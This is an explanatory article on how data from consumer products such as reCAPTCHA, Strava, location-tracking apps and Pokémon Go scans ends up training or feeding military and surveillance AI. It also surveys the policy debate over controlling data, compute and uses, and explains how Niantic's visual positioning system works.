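# Consumer products as sources of training data for military and surveillance AI

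## How a consumer product produces training data for other uses

Many consumer products, from dating sites and games to messaging apps and chatbots, collect photographs, scans, messages or conversations from their users. Many of these products are free. Companies use some of this material to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of those systems are later used in military or surveillance work. There are often several companies between the consumer product and the armed force or police agency.

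The reCAPTCHA test, which websites use to keep out automated programs, is a familiar civilian example of the basic mechanism. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) describes its early version, in which a visitor had to type two words. The system had the correct answer for one of them. The other came from a scanned book and had defeated text-recognition software. If the visitor typed the first word correctly, the system treated the visitor as human and accepted the second answer too. Visitors only wanted to reach the page behind the test, but together they transcribed more than 440 million words with an accuracy above 99%. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and in 2014 introduced a second version that asks some visitors to label images instead.

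The answers people give in a consumer product can be used to train a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model an example, such as a photograph together with the word "bicycle". The model produces a guess, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. The developer repeats this over a great many examples, the training data, which takes a lot of processing power (compute). The word "bicycle" is a label, a statement of the right answer that usually comes from a person. Some training needs no such labels. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the text itself supplies the answer, so messages and conversations are useful even if nobody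 has labelled them.

A trained model can run without its training data, so a police force can use a face-recognition model without ever seeing any of the photographs it was trained on.

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Consumer data can enter at either stage. One app's photographs might be a tiny share of the billions of web images used to train a foundation model but make up most of a fine-tuning set. Many of the resulting models are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military or surveillance uses. For example, the same face-recognition model can sort a holiday album or search for a person in a crowd.

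### The data pipeline, step by step

The data pipeline carries data from a product's users into a trained model and from there into another product. It starts with something the user wants, such as getting past a login page, showing friends a morning run, or knowing when to pray. This incentive affects the quality of the data as well as the quantity. For example, reCAPTCHA users who mistyped the known word had to try again with a new pair, which gave them a reason to type carefully.

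The next step is capture, in which a product often records more than the user expects. For *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, Joseph Cox (2020) tested Muslim Pro, an app that shows prayer times and the direction of Mecca. He saw it send a data broker the phone's coordinates, model and wifi network name, along with the time. The app needs only the coordinates to find the direction of Mecca.

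People also label data simply by using a product. Someone who tags a friend in a photograph links a face to a name. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up tells the developer which answers people prefer. A position fix links an image to the place where the user took it, which gives scans by players of the game Pokémon Go much of their value for positioning. Users of Strava, an app for recording exercise, label each outing by activity, and the cycling site road.cc showed that the company's public map can filter by these labels. Movement traces labelled "run" or "ride" could train a model to tell a runner from a cyclist, whether or not anyone at Strava ever considered it.

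Users also accept terms, which should in principle disclose any later military use. Bubble level, a spirit-level app with more than ten million downloads, passed its users' locations to the broker X-Mode, which sold data to US defence contractors. The app's pop-up for new users listed tailored ads, analytics and "civic, market and scientific research about traffic and crowds", but did not mention contractors. The developer told Cox that he had overlooked the two contractors on X-Mode's client list. Chris Hoofnagle, of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, thought an ordinary consumer would not have military uses in mind even after reading the disclosures.

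Later recipients of the data depend on its provenance, the record of where it came from, the terms on which a company collected it and what was done with it. That record can lose detail with every resale. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights nonprofit, wrote in its *Comments in response to the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Consent Order* (2024) that location data seems to "flow like a river among brokers", who combine it with other data and repackage it, so by the end it may be unknown where the data was collected.

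The developer then trains a model, often on a mixture of sources, and provides it to a new customer. The developer may license the weights, sell access to the model over the internet, or fine-tune a version on the customer's own data. By then, several companies may stand between that customer and the consumer who accepted the original product's terms.

### Raw data, training data and finished models

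Press accounts often confuse three uses of consumer data. An agency can obtain raw data and analyze it as intelligence. A developer can train a model on the data, as the image-recognition company Clarifai did with photographs it received from the dating site OkCupid. Or a company can sell a trained model to an agency that never receives the data. The same data may be used in all three ways, but evidence of one use does not prove that the others occurred.

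The Strava heat map is a clear case of raw data serving as intelligence. In late 2017 Strava published a world map of its users' exercise, built from more than a billion activities by over 10 million people and some three trillion position points. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed military bases. His later article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*, described his findings, including secret US outposts for training local forces against Islamic State. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) explained that individual routes stand out where there is little other activity. Millions of jogs in Central Park blend into one glow, but a single soldier's patrol path is visible on a remote base. Satellite images already showed most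 of the sites, and the map added the movements of the people inside them.

The Pentagon responded in August 2018 by banning apps and devices with location functions in operational areas, but the problem continued. A British investigation in 2026 found more than 1,300 Strava users who had publicly posted activities from military bases in the Middle East, most under their real names. *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), reports that 76% of the running routes at one Jordanian air base began or ended at the same block of quarters. Iranian missiles aimed at that block in July 2026 killed three US soldiers. The link between the running routes and the strike is an inference. Iran has not confirmed that it used Strava data, and an unnamed US official denied that data tracking played an important part in the attacks. Strava replied that users can limit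 who sees their activities and that it had changed the heat map after 2018.

The sale of app location data to US military buyers is better documented. Cox found two parallel streams. In one, US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a Babel Street product. A former employee said that the user draws a shape on a map, sees every device that Babel Street has on record there, and then follows one device to wherever else it has been. The data carried no names, but the same employee said that staff could absolutely identify a person from it. Procurement records list a bundle of extra licences for Locate X and a text-analysis product at about $90,600. The command confirmed the purchase and said it supported missions overseas.

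The other stream came from X-Mode, which paid app developers to build its tracking code into their apps. X-Mode said the code was in about 400 apps. In *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, described the main product as unanalysed, timestamped coordinates tied to each phone's advertising identifier. X-Mode's website had listed two defence contractors, Sierra Nevada Corporation and Systems & Technology Research, among its partners. In September 2020, X-Mode's lawyers told Senator Ron Wyden's office that the company sold data from phones in the United States to US military customers through contractors. X-Mode told Cox that this work was international and centred on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and Covid-19 hotspots.

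*U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps* (Misbar, 2020) examined a simplified version of the story that spread on social media, which claimed that Muslim Pro had sold its users to the US military. Muslim Pro denied selling data to the military and said that it would stop sharing data with X-Mode. Cox found evidence of a less direct route. His tests documented the transfer of data from the app to X-Mode, and X-Mode's lawyers acknowledged that it sold data to military customers through contractors. These two facts make it reasonable to infer, but do not prove, that an armed service received the records of Muslim Pro's users in particular. Cox knew of no specific operation that had used such data.

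Apple and Google then closed the main channel. In December 2020 they told developers to remove X-Mode's code or risk losing their place in the app stores, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The app stores were a chokepoint because every developer had to go through them and few companies controlled them, so a rule set there applied to everyone. But X-Mode also bought location data from other brokers, so this did not cut off all its data.

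In 2024 the FTC settled with X-Mode and its successor Outlogic, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations. One allegation was that X-Mode had not told users of its own apps that it sold their data to government contractors for national security purposes. The FTC's *Decision and Order* covers "any model, algorithm or derived data" built from location data that the company had collected without proper consent, so the FTC had considered that the data might be used for training. However, the order's definition of location data excludes data collected abroad and used by federal bodies for national security. If X-Mode's account of its contractor work is right, much of that work falls outside the order.

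Adversaries can also use commercial location data against the armed forces that buy it. In April 2026, US Central Command told Wyden that it had received several threat reports of adversaries using such data to target or watch its personnel (Satter 2026, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*).

Analysts in the Strava and X-Mode cases used the data directly rather than to train a model. They looked at a bright line on a map or followed one phone out of a building, and no account of either case describes a military model trained on the data. A buyer could have trained one on the same records, but that would be a further step and would need its own evidence. The distinction matters in practice because location records go stale as people move, so a customer who loses the feed soon loses most of the benefit. A trained model keeps working after the feed stops,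 even if the company deletes the data.

### What a second use costs

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a barrel of oil. Data is non-rival. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) starts from the observation that many firms can use a person's location history, medical records or driving data at the same time. An early abstract by Jones and Tonetti links this to Paul Romer's 1990 work on ideas, which are also non-rival. If it costs F to assemble a dataset and c to copy it, n users pay an average of F/n + c each. For digital files c is close to zero, and the average cost falls with each additional user.

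Suppose that 10 million people use a photo app and each labels 20 photographs a year. At 5 cents a label, the resulting 200 million labels are worth $10 million a year, or one dollar per user, which may be why few users think of themselves as suppliers. Every later buyer can use the same labels, so with ten buyers the average cost per buyer falls to half a cent a label.

The figure of 5 cents per label is plausible. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA, cites a Google price list of $35 to $129 per 1,000 labelled items, or 3.5 to 12.9 cents each. At those prices, the app's yearly output would be worth between $7 million and about $26 million. The study uses the same prices to value some 250 billion reCAPTCHA answers at $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion "per each sale". That total is best treated as an upper limit, because the prices come from a service that labels data to order and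 hardly any buyer would want 250 billion answers, many of them presumably to the same questions. The same caution applies to the photo app, since a buyer who needs one million labels saves $50,000 however many more are available.

Data is easy to copy, but companies do not always want to share it. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data for fear that a rival will use it to displace them. A defence contractor does not compete for a photo app's users, so this is a weaker reason to refuse a military buyer. Jones and Tonetti prefer to give consumers the property rights to their data, so that people weigh their own privacy against the money from selling it widely. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, replied that such conclusions depend on how the two define data and rivalry. In the location trade, X-Mode paid the app developer rather than the consumer, advertising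 $1,500 a month for an app with 50,000 daily users in the United States, or about three cents per user.

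## Three views on what should be controlled

Consumer data costs little to copy and resell, so the market does little to keep it away from military and surveillance developers. Some researchers want rules that would keep the data out of those developers' models. Others think data is too hard to police and would instead control the hardware used to train models, or who can use them. Senior Pentagon officials worry instead that limits on civilian technology will leave the armed forces without technology their rivals have.

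### Control at the source

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling the data. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West wrote it at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, and Meredith Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. They first object that debate on the dangers of foundation models had concentrated on whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They call that risk hypothetical, whereas armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Their main example is a group of Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal information and, by their account, contributed to a heavy civilian death toll in Gaza.

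They argue that the rules that came out of the weapons debate miss this kind of military AI. One such rule was a compute threshold in a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models of biological sequences. Almost no model had reached the higher figure in 2024, and a military developer seldom needs to, because a small model built for one task can outperform a large general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act has its own threshold of 10²⁵.

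*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image segmentation, which divides a picture into regions that each show one kind of object. Its uses include assessing damage to buildings and picking out targets. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million weights, scored 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test where PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion weights, scored 73.4. The comparison shows that size is a poor guide to ability, but it does not isolate the effect of training data because the models also differ in design.

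Another common proposal is to keep a model's weights secret. Khlaaf and colleagues think this gives little protection, because an attacker can learn a great deal by querying the model as any customer would. Membership inference tests whether a given item was in the training data, model inversion recovers training examples from the model's answers, and model extraction uses the answers to train an imitation. Khlaaf and colleagues call the argument over publishing weights futile, which goes too far. One of the attacks they cite recovered only "part" of a production language model, according to the work's title. Still, people in defence circles have since begun to worry about imitation too. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries don't need to break into military systems if they can copy the publicly released models underneath.

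The third view is that the data should be controlled. Khlaaf and colleagues note that neural networks date from the 1960s to the 1980s and that AI runs on familiar kinds of software and hardware, much of it already subject to export rules. The distinctive thing about an AI system is what it has learned. Developers train commercial models on personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers, and details that help an advertiser choose an audience can also help an intelligence service choose whom to watch. In their account, a model trained on these details links commercial personal data to target lists. They doubt that anyone can reliably remove the details afterwards. In one study they cite, which used simple models, trying to make a model forget a person's record gave attackers a way to reconstruct it.

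Khlaaf and colleagues also make a security argument that a defence ministry might find more persuasive. Engineers who build weapons and other safety-critical systems must document every component back to its source, a requirement called traceability. Nobody can do that for a commercial model trained on much of the web and then adjusted with ratings from a large, scattered workforce. An adversary could plant malicious examples on web pages that a developer will later scrape, or give deliberately bad ratings. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

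Khlaaf and colleagues therefore recommend that governments treat personal information in training data as a national security risk and require traceability for any military AI. They also want governments to find out whether military-only foundation models are feasible and more accurate, and to limit their own purchases of data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Finally, they would extend restrictions on the sale of personal data to models trained on it, which would change more for consumer products than their other recommendations. A 2024 US order restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern" but did not stop companies from selling those countries models trained on the same records.

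The best reply starts from Khlaaf and colleagues' own concession that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy are not foundation models. Stripping personal data from commercial chatbots would therefore have changed nothing in Gaza. When they wrote, the evidence connecting foundation models to targeting was mostly proposals and sales material, such as a Microsoft pitch to use the image generator DALL-E to train battlefield systems and an advertisement by the contractor Primer for automatic targeting reports. Armed forces have since adopted commercial models in earnest. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified US networks, and *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026) describes the military's struggle to remove it from mission-critical systems. This makes the warning about untraceable components more pressing, but it still does not show that personal data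 inside the models has helped anyone find a target.

Separating military models from commercial ones also has drawbacks. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data. Its developers would need data, and brokers already sell to defence contractors, so banning military use of commercial models without limiting government data purchases might increase demand for consumer records.

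### Proposals for governing training data

*Mind the Gap* is mostly diagnosis. A more practical set of tools appeared two months later, when Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, made five main proposals for different points in the data pipeline:

- People who produce data would plant canary tokens in it. These are unique markers that should appear nowhere else, so a model that reproduces one has almost certainly trained on the data.
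- Developers would filter dangerous material out of their training sets.
- Developers and data vendors would have to report what their datasets contain.
- Both would protect datasets, and the programs that generate them, from theft.
- Vendors would check the identity of their customers, as banks do.

The last proposal fits the trade in consumer data most closely, but X-Mode already knew that it was selling to military contractors, while the users of the apps did not. A customer check would have helped those users only if it came with a rule about which customers to refuse, or a duty to tell users who the customers were. Hausenloy and colleagues were concerned with the most advanced models and what these might enable, and in a footnote they leave private consumer data to existing privacy law. They also acknowledge that data is difficult to control because it is non-rival, often hard to withhold,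 easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise.

Biology has the most developed scheme. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 includes the genetic sequences of virus variants that experiments have shown to spread more easily than the natural strain. The paper proposes keeping sensitive data in trusted research environments, where approved scientists run their code on the data and may take out only results that someone has checked. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside.

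There is some evidence that withholding data matters. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model predicted the fitness of human-infecting viruses poorly. But other researchers, some of whom helped design the scheme, later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses and got better predictions, including of which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their levels assume a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data. If models can work out dangerous properties from harmless sequences, they will have to redraw the levels.

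Consumer data fits this template badly. Only laboratories can measure how well a virus variant spreads, and few people need the results, so a government can restrict a small hazardous category and leave the rest open. A photo app has no such category, because the same pictures can serve a harmless task or a harmful one, and the hazard depends on which task someone chooses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related difficulty with filtering, which seems to limit harmful abilities better when developers remove a broad field of knowledge than when they target a narrow behaviour.

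Military buyers could impose provenance rules, since a developer who wants the contract has to accept its terms. US buyers have not yet done so. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a study of the Pentagon's software-buying rules, those rules require plans for protecting data and securing rights to it but set no minimum requirements for information about where training data comes from. A programme office could therefore comply without knowing whether a contractor's images came from a dating site.

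### Control of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, look for the input to AI that a government can most easily get hold of. They compare compute with data, algorithms and human talent on four properties and also score the finished model. Their scores for compute, data and the model are:

| Property | Compute | Data | Trained model |
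|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can a regulator see it? | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability: can a regulator keep someone from using it? | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability: can a regulator measure it? | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentration: do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because training a large model requires a large building, and a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Consumer data is far harder to detect, since ten million photographs of 200 kilobytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The data is easier to observe while it is being collected. Cox needed only a phone and some technical skill to see Muslim Pro send coordinates to X-Mode, but he could not see what happened to them afterward.

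Chips are more excludable than data. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Data is excludable only while its first holder keeps it. A dating site can refuse to share its photographs with an AI company, but once it has shared them it depends on contracts, which weaken each time the data is resold or crosses a border. When Apple and Google removed X-Mode's code from apps, they stopped new records from being collected through those apps but did not remove the records already collected.

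Regulators can count chips and look up their speed, but a count of photographs is much less informative because a photograph's value to a developer depends on what the developer already has. The millionth picture of the Eiffel Tower adds almost nothing to a model that works out where a camera is, while the first pictures of an ordinary side street may add a lot. A limit of, say, one million images would therefore treat very different collections alike.

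Consumer data scores best on concentration, higher than the low score for data in general would suggest. The supply of chips is extremely concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced printing process, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Nobody has comparable control over photographs or text, but some kinds of consumer data have a single large holder. According to the newspaper *Trouw*, as cited in NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players* (2026), Niantic Spatial used scans from millions of players to help build a navigation system for use in military drones and robots. A regulator who wanted to control those scans would have to deal with only one company, as long as no other source would serve the same purpose.

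Consumer data is most like compute when a company first collects it, and stops resembling it after the first sale. This supports the source-control camp's preference for acting early. A rule that applies only once a military product appears would take effect when the data is hardest to control.

Compute control also has a serious gap, because it can miss small models. Gupta and colleagues list an estimate of 7.6 × 10²¹ operations for training LVM-3B, a vision model with 3 billion weights. That is about 13,000 times below the old US reporting threshold, and a face recogniser can be much smaller. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit and say specialised military AI probably needs other approaches. They also advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and spare ordinary users, so lowering the threshold enough to catch a face recogniser would conflict with that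 advice.

Compute controls could affect the use of consumer data when a large foundation model is trained, before anyone fine-tunes it for a military customer. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), which argues for governing data before models, accepts that data is hard to police and that large-scale training is not. But detecting a training run does not reveal what data went into it. The paper concludes that regulators need to control both data and compute, which seems right for any model large enough for them to detect its training.

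There is also a case against making hardware controls very powerful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that officials could use them for other purposes, such as watching legitimate researchers or denying chips to political opponents. Anyone who supports these controls as a way to limit surveillance has to consider who will run the monitoring.

### Control of uses and buyers

Another approach regulates how people use the finished model instead of its inputs. This is attractive for dual-use technology because a rule against tracking protesters, for example, targets the harm without restricting the model's harmless uses. Gupta and colleagues lean this way when they attribute the risk to a combination of model, data and purpose. Government buyers are also easier to observe than data. Cox documented the military's interest in Locate X partly from procurement records, though classified purchases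 leave no such public record.

Sastry and colleagues doubt that rules on use are enough by themselves. Running a copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so a regulator will struggle to find every copy, and spies or criminals can steal weights and ignore the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further for the most dangerous systems, arguing that governments that want to keep the option of restraint must stop the training, because nobody can verify that every copy of a trained model is gone. Its argument is about models that could cause a catastrophe, but it is at least as hard to find every copy of a small face recogniser, which runs on ordinary hardware.

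When the user is a government, the party to be restrained is often the one that makes the rules. Suppliers can try to restrain it through contract terms, as Anthropic did in 2026. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) recounts the dispute. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use cases". Anthropic refused, citing mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to foreign adversaries and in practice bars defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge in San Francisco sided with Anthropic in the summer. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive jurisdiction over such designations, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Seventeen former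 national security officials have asked it to rehear the case.

The episode shows both the strength and the limits of control by suppliers. Months after the designation, the military was still having trouble replacing Claude, so the company's refusal did make things harder for its customer. But the Pentagon also found other suppliers, and Toh and Mullins report that the new contracts appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. One company's terms have little effect if a competitor will sign without them. They would have more effect if every supplier had to include them, which requires a law.

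### The case for defence use

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, drew the opposite lesson from the same dispute, that no single private firm should set the armed forces' rules. The underlying argument is about legitimacy. Armed forces answer to elected officials, legislators and courts, while a company's usage policy is controlled by its management. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes the practical argument that a supplier can change its policy, update its model or withdraw its service, and that each of these can narrow what a commander is able to do. It proposes designing military systems so that the state can replace any one model.

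Toh and Mullins answer that the Pentagon created this dependence itself by outsourcing its technology needs to private industry for decades. This doesn't refute Michael, but it suggests that changing suppliers won't solve the problem, because a different firm would then hold the same power. Michael also supports some controls. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls* reports that he would use export controls, among other executive powers, to restrain AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. He and Anthropic disagree about who should hold the controls.

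Supporters of defence use can also argue from history that useful general tools spread whatever governments do. The US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, and in the 1990s it relaxed its export rules on strong encryption after long resistance. Elbaum's warning about copied models fits this pattern. On this argument, a country gains nothing by denying its own army a civilian technique that every other army will get. The argument is strong for published methods and released models, but much weaker for a private dataset with one holder, which does not tend to spread until somebody sells it. Elbaum's warning also counts against the Pentagon's position, because others can copy the advantage a military gains by building on public models.

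The argument officials press hardest is that rivals will not abstain. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots, which is very different from the operational use that Rathbun's advice concerns. The officer was responding to calls to slow AI development, so applying his argument to consumer data takes a further step. An army may well need face recognition or navigation that works without satellites, but that doesn't mean it needs photographs or scans from people who thought they were playing a game. If it can get an equivalent model from data it collects or buys openly, it can leave the consumer data alone without disarming.

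Another argument is that a model trained on users' data does not hand that data over. This is partly right, because a model's weights are usually far too small to contain every example, but models do memorise some of their training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model as "a container of data as well as a function", citing a 2023 attack that extracted training text from ChatGPT. The main objection would apply even if a model memorised nothing, because people's photographs would still have helped to build a tool that they might have refused to help with.

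The other argument is that the users agreed. They accepted terms that were often broad, and a company that keeps to its terms has done what it promised. This is a real legal defence and may be decisive in court. Its moral force depends on what users could have understood. The pop-up in the spirit-level app mentioned traffic research but not defence contractors, and *Trouw* described the Pokémon Go players as contributing unknowingly. Even full disclosure would leave a problem, because the company may not know its future customers when it writes the terms. Someone who agreed in 2016 to let a game improve its maps could hardly have agreed to a drone contract that did not yet exist.

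### Four questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much to trust a government or what counts as consent. The rest is about facts, and four questions matter most.

The consumer data's contribution is best judged by comparing the military model with the one its developer could have built from substitute data, whether public, purchased, purpose-collected or synthetic. If the two would perform about equally well, controlling the consumer data would not have prevented the capability, and the case for source control would have to rest on privacy and consent. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, suggest that synthetic data may weaken both data and compute controls. If the consumer data made a large difference, advocates of compute control have overlooked an important input, and supporters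 of defence use could no longer argue that the tool would have been built anyway, though they would have a stronger reason to want the data.

Traceability means that an outsider can find out what a model was trained on. Without it, rules on training data depend on developers' honesty and records, and source controls can be enforced only at the company that collects the data. Controls on uses and buyers would be less affected, since a regulator can check what a police force does with a model without knowing what it was trained on. Reliable tests for training data would weaken the main argument for controlling compute instead, which is that data is too hard to police. They would also count against the claim that learning from data does not transfer it, because membership inference works by finding traces of particular items in a model's behaviour, and more accurate results mean the model has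 kept more of its data.

The choice among these views also depends on how far the law reaches. Privacy regulators may be able to stop a company from selling data but unable to control copies abroad or purchases for national security. The FTC's order against X-Mode has a gap of this kind. In that case, source control would bind the companies that sell to advertisers but miss the customers its supporters worry about most. Rules on use would do no better if courts always deferred to the defence ministry, and the 2026 ruling for the Pentagon is a bad sign for suppliers who want to set such rules by contract. Compute controls would be weakened least because they apply to hardware. But if regulators can order a company to destroy a trained model, and can enforce the order after the model has been sold, governments could reverse military reuse. The argument that civilian tools inevitably spread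 would then be much weaker.

Controls on data at its source have to act before the harm, so they depend on foresight. Bloomfield and colleagues can sort pathogen data into levels because biologists have some idea of which measurements are dangerous. If a company's data and patents give no useful sign of what it will later build, a regulator has to either restrict ordinary data collection very widely or wait for the military product, and waiting favours controls on use. If the signs are good, the regulator can act early. Companies that supply armed forces would also find it harder to argue that users consented, because they could have told users about a military use that outsiders could foresee.

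## Pokémon Go scans and positioning without GPS

Niantic, the developer of Pokémon Go, publicly described most of the steps by which it turned players' videos into a navigation product, so this case is easier to follow than most. The game, released in 2016, sends players to real places to catch virtual creatures. Many of these places are PokéStops, landmarks such as statues and fountains where players collect items. Niantic specialised in augmented reality (AR), in which a phone draws virtual objects into its camera's view of the world. To show a creature hiding behind a real bench, the software needs the positions of the bench and the camera to within a few centimetres. Satellite positioning is off by about five metres even in good conditions, so Niantic asked players to film the places.

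### Scanning for rewards

Announcements from the time show that Pokémon Go players began scanning in 2020, though most press accounts from 2026, including one on the drone news site DroneXL, give 2021. Taylor (2026), in the *Guardian* article *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, writes that PokéStops themselves arrived in an update in 2021. According to Niantic's *Reality Blending and PokéStop Scanning Come to Pokémon GO* (2020), players of an older Niantic game, Ingress, had already scanned hundreds of thousands of points of interest by May 2020, and Pokémon Go players at level 40 were due to start in early June. *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning coming to AR functionality* (Pokémon GO, 2020) records that scanning was extended to level 20 on 9 September. In October, Pokémon GO (2020) announced that scanning would count as a daily Field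 Research task, one of the small assignments that earn players rewards.

Niantic asked for videos of up to ten seconds, taken from as many angles as possible. It promised to blur faces and licence plates automatically and said it would not tie the videos to player accounts. It said it would use the videos to improve AR in the game and to build a 3-D map "for games and future apps". For example, it said the map might help Snorlax, a Pokémon, find a good patch of grass for a nap.

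Scanning was always optional. DroneXL, retelling an investigation by the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, reports that Niantic asked separately for permission to keep the footage, under extra terms that gave it a transferable licence with the right to sublicense. Players who read those terms could have learned that other companies might receive the videos, but not which companies or for what purpose. One player, Floris De Hingh, told *Trouw* that he had scanned the inside of his own flat as well as public landmarks. Because Niantic did not link videos to accounts, a player who regretted such a scan would probably struggle to have it found and deleted.

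### How a photograph gives a position

Niantic used the videos to build its Visual Positioning System (VPS), which locates a camera without satellite signals by comparing its images with a map or model of the place. *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) describes two kinds of map that the service uses.

The older kind comes from a technique called structure from motion. Software picks out distinctive spots in each image, such as the corner of a window, and finds the same spots in images taken from other angles. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, so the size of the shift indicates depth. The software then looks for the set of camera positions and three-dimensional points that best accounts for all the images at once. Let X_j be the location of point j, let R_i and t_i be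 the rotation and shift that describe where camera i stood and which way it faced, and let x_ij be the pixel at which the point appears. The software minimises

Σ ‖x_ij − π(R_i X_j + t_i)‖²

where π is the rule by which a lens projects a point in space onto a flat image. The result is a cloud of points and a position for every camera. Images alone determine the shape of this cloud but not its size, because a model village photographed from close up looks the same as a real village from farther away. Niantic's scans come with positioning information, which can supply the scale and tie the cloud to a spot on the globe.

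To locate a new photograph, the software keeps the map fixed and solves for six unknowns, three for the camera's location and three for its direction. Each match between a spot in the photograph and a known point on the map gives two equations, one for the spot's horizontal position in the picture and one for its vertical position. Three matches are therefore the minimum, and a fourth usually settles which of the possible solutions is correct. The software uses many more and throws out those that disagree with the rest. DroneXL writes that two reference points can be enough. That works if the device also has an accelerometer, because the direction of gravity fixes two of the three angles and leaves only four unknowns.

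Positioning from camera images becomes less precise with distance. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, one pixel covers a centimetre on a wall 15 metres away and a metre on the ground 1,500 metres below. A phone in front of a fountain can therefore get a position accurate to centimetres, but a high-flying drone with the same camera cannot.

### From one network per place to a general model

The newer kind of map is a small neural network. In ACE, a method that Niantic's researchers published in 2023, a network takes a patch of an image and outputs the three-dimensional coordinates of whatever the patch shows. The geometry described above then gives the camera's position. The network learns from images of a single place, and its weights replace the point cloud. ACE needs training images with known camera positions, but ACE Zero (2024) does not. It trains a network on a single image, uses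 the network to position overlapping images, and retrains on the larger set, repeating the last two steps until it can place no more images.

Brachmann and Prisacariu report that Niantic had trained more than 50 million of these networks, with over 150 trillion weights in total, or about 3 million each. At two bytes a weight, one network takes up about 6 megabytes, roughly the size of one or two phone photographs, though it replaces thousands of images. The total number of weights is large mostly because Niantic had mapped so many places, so it isn't comparable to the size of a single large language model. Niantic had an average of about five networks for each of the 10 million locations that players had scanned, and only about a million of those locations were live in the service. All the networks together would fill about 300 terabytes, but a device needs only the few that cover its surroundings.

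A network trained on one place works only for views close to those in its training data. Brachmann and Prisacariu give the example of a church that players have filmed only from the front. The local network cannot locate somebody standing behind the church because it has no data on the back. Networks trained on other places have covered thousands of churches, front and back. In November 2024 Niantic announced a plan to combine what these networks have learned in a Large Geospatial Model, a foundation model that would estimate what the back of a church looks like based on the others.

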